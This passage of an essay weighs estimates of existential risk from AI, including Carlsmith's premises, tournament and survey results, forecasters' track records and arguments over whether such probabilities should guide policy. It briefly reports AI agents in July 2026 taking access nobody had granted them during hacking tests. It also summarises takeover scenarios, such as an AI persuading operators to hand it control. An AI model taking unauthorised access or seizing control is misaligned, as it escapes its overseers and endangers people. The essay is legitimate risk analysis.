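| Humanity permanently loses power, if it does | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six premises are true | 5% | 0.2% |

The two sides nearly agree about how likely AI is to cause a trillion dollars of damage. They mostly disagree about whether people would then recover, which is the question about institutions. But the superforecasters' own figures for the fifth premise ranged from almost zero to 70% when they first answered alone.

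When asked directly for the overall probability, they gave 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. Some critics think long chains of premises push estimates down, because people don't fully imagine the earlier premises being true and hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Carlsmith also notes that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so multiplying their probabilities leaves out some risk.

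He lowered his own estimate only a little in response. The written arguments didn't persuade him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on events decades away. He also thinks the sixth premise, about how bad it would be if people permanently lost power, is largely a question of ethics, which forecasting skill doesn't settle.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked forecasters and experts about human extinction by 2100 and encouraged them to persuade each other. The institute reported on the tournament in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the results for extinction caused by AI.

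| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. Extinction is also a more extreme outcome than the loss of power in Carlsmith's fifth premise, and RAND's study suggests that killing everyone would be very hard. A forecaster could therefore give extinction a very low probability and still think a lasting takeover is much more likely.

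Months of discussion did little to close the gap, and the tournament's report says that "few minds were changed" despite payments for persuading others. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's article, said that his group hardly argued and that people put less effort into the numbers than outsiders assume. The disagreement is therefore weaker evidence than if both sides had worked through each other's best arguments.

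The forecasters' explanations were mostly informal stories about what a powerful AI might do. Some forecasters imagined it persuading the operators of critical systems to give it control, and others thought it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander noted that participants rated AI the most likely cause of extinction and suggested this may be because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. His own estimate for AI was 33%.

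The institute later brought sceptical and worried forecasters together to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that evidence about alignment would most change the worried group's minds. The sceptics cared more about whether new lethal technologies appeared and whether AI systems showed harmful power-seeking. Evidence about jobs or general AI progress would not have moved either group much. The two groups disagreed less about the distant future, so some of the sceptics' confidence may come from expecting the danger later, rather than from believing that people will always stay in control.

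The break-ins of July 2026 provide some of the evidence the sceptics wanted, though much less than an AI that resisted removal for months would. The agents took access that nobody had given them, but they did so during tests of hacking ability and didn't try to keep lasting power.

A later survey of 2,778 published AI researchers found a median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power within 100 years, according to *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*. The average was 14.4%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics have faulted such surveys because researchers who reply may differ from those who don't.

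### What the forecasters' record can tell us

We will have to wait decades to score these forecasts of catastrophe, but we can already check shorter-term predictions about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, though many readers accused him at the time of believing the industry's hype.

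Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that the median forecast for 2025 was close on most of the tests it covers. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, forecasters expected a score of 40% and the best model reached 40.7%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. An AI that took computers and money without permission would rely heavily on hacking, so this error matters more here than one in math would.

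Todd compared forecasts of how fast AI would progress, not forecasts of catastrophe. A superforecaster who expected AI to improve slowly could still be right that governments would contain a dangerous system. The superforecasters' strongest record is in politics, and how governments respond to a crisis is partly a political question. But if AI improves faster than they expect, institutions will have less time to learn from each failure, so their 5% for the fifth premise may be too low. That possibility is a reason to raise the estimate, though nobody can say by how much.

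AI forecasts might eventually provide a new kind of evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a particular party won an election. Five of Carlsmith's six premises are conditional, so good results on ordinary questions aren't yet a reason to trust an AI's estimate for the fifth premise.

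### Whether these probabilities mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases or a trusted theory. An insurer can count car accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how often small ones hit and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has no similar past cases and no such theory, so forecasters are guessing.

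The pseudonymous blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the people AI has killed so far would probably give a very low estimate of extinction risk, but that this estimate would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another rule, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. They add that people worried about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which may push the published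 estimates up.

They also argue on political grounds that a government that limits what people can do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't such a reason. They conclude that the government should prefer measures that help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development that only a high estimate of the risk would justify.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against precise numbers is strong, but it doesn't support all the policies they base on it. A reader of their essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restricting AI would increase it, as they say it probably would.

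The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war have a similar problem, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a less speculative risk. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. The group also recalls the first weeks of covid, when some people saw cases growing exponentially and others thought a global pandemic was too speculative to plan for. Governments had to decide what to do before anyone could settle the argument. The covid example shows that waiting for certainty can do harm, but people choose such examples knowing how they ended, and many other predicted disasters never happened.

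A product manager at Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can check who was right. This works for forecasts of AI progress, as Todd's comparison shows, but much less well for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to check them if extinction happened.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but nobody can make the same sort of estimate for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Most forecasts therefore already include some guess about how well people will respond. If superforecasters give a low estimate of risk because they expect governments to act, a government can't cite that estimate as a reason to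 do nothing.

A single average can also hide how much the risk depends on institutions. In the earlier example, the total risk was 6.9%, but it was 0.7% with strong institutions and 13% with weak ones. Bates makes a similar point about multiplying uncertain probabilities in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. His best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, but he stressed that averages mislead when the probability of each step could be wrong by orders of magnitude. For a decision-maker, finding out whether institutions are strong or weak may be more useful than refining the average.

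Decisions still require some weighting of outcomes, even if nobody writes down a number. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who weighs the wealth that AI might bring against the risk of extinction. In the model, even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety, and in some cases the planner prefers not to develop the most powerful AI. If extra wealth keeps making people better off without limit, the planner may accept the risk, but would still pay a great deal to reduce it. These results depend on a probability that somebody has to choose, as in any calculation of this kind.

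A government could act without settling the dispute over the fifth premise. Carlsmith's figures imply a 14% chance that AI will do at least $1 trillion of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' figures imply 10%. On either estimate, a measure that cut the chance by a tenth would be worth at least $10 billion, before discounting for the delay and without counting worse outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call the 10% a guess, but a government that refused to spend $10 billion on such a measure would also be guessing, either that the damage was less likely than 10% or that the measure wouldn't work.
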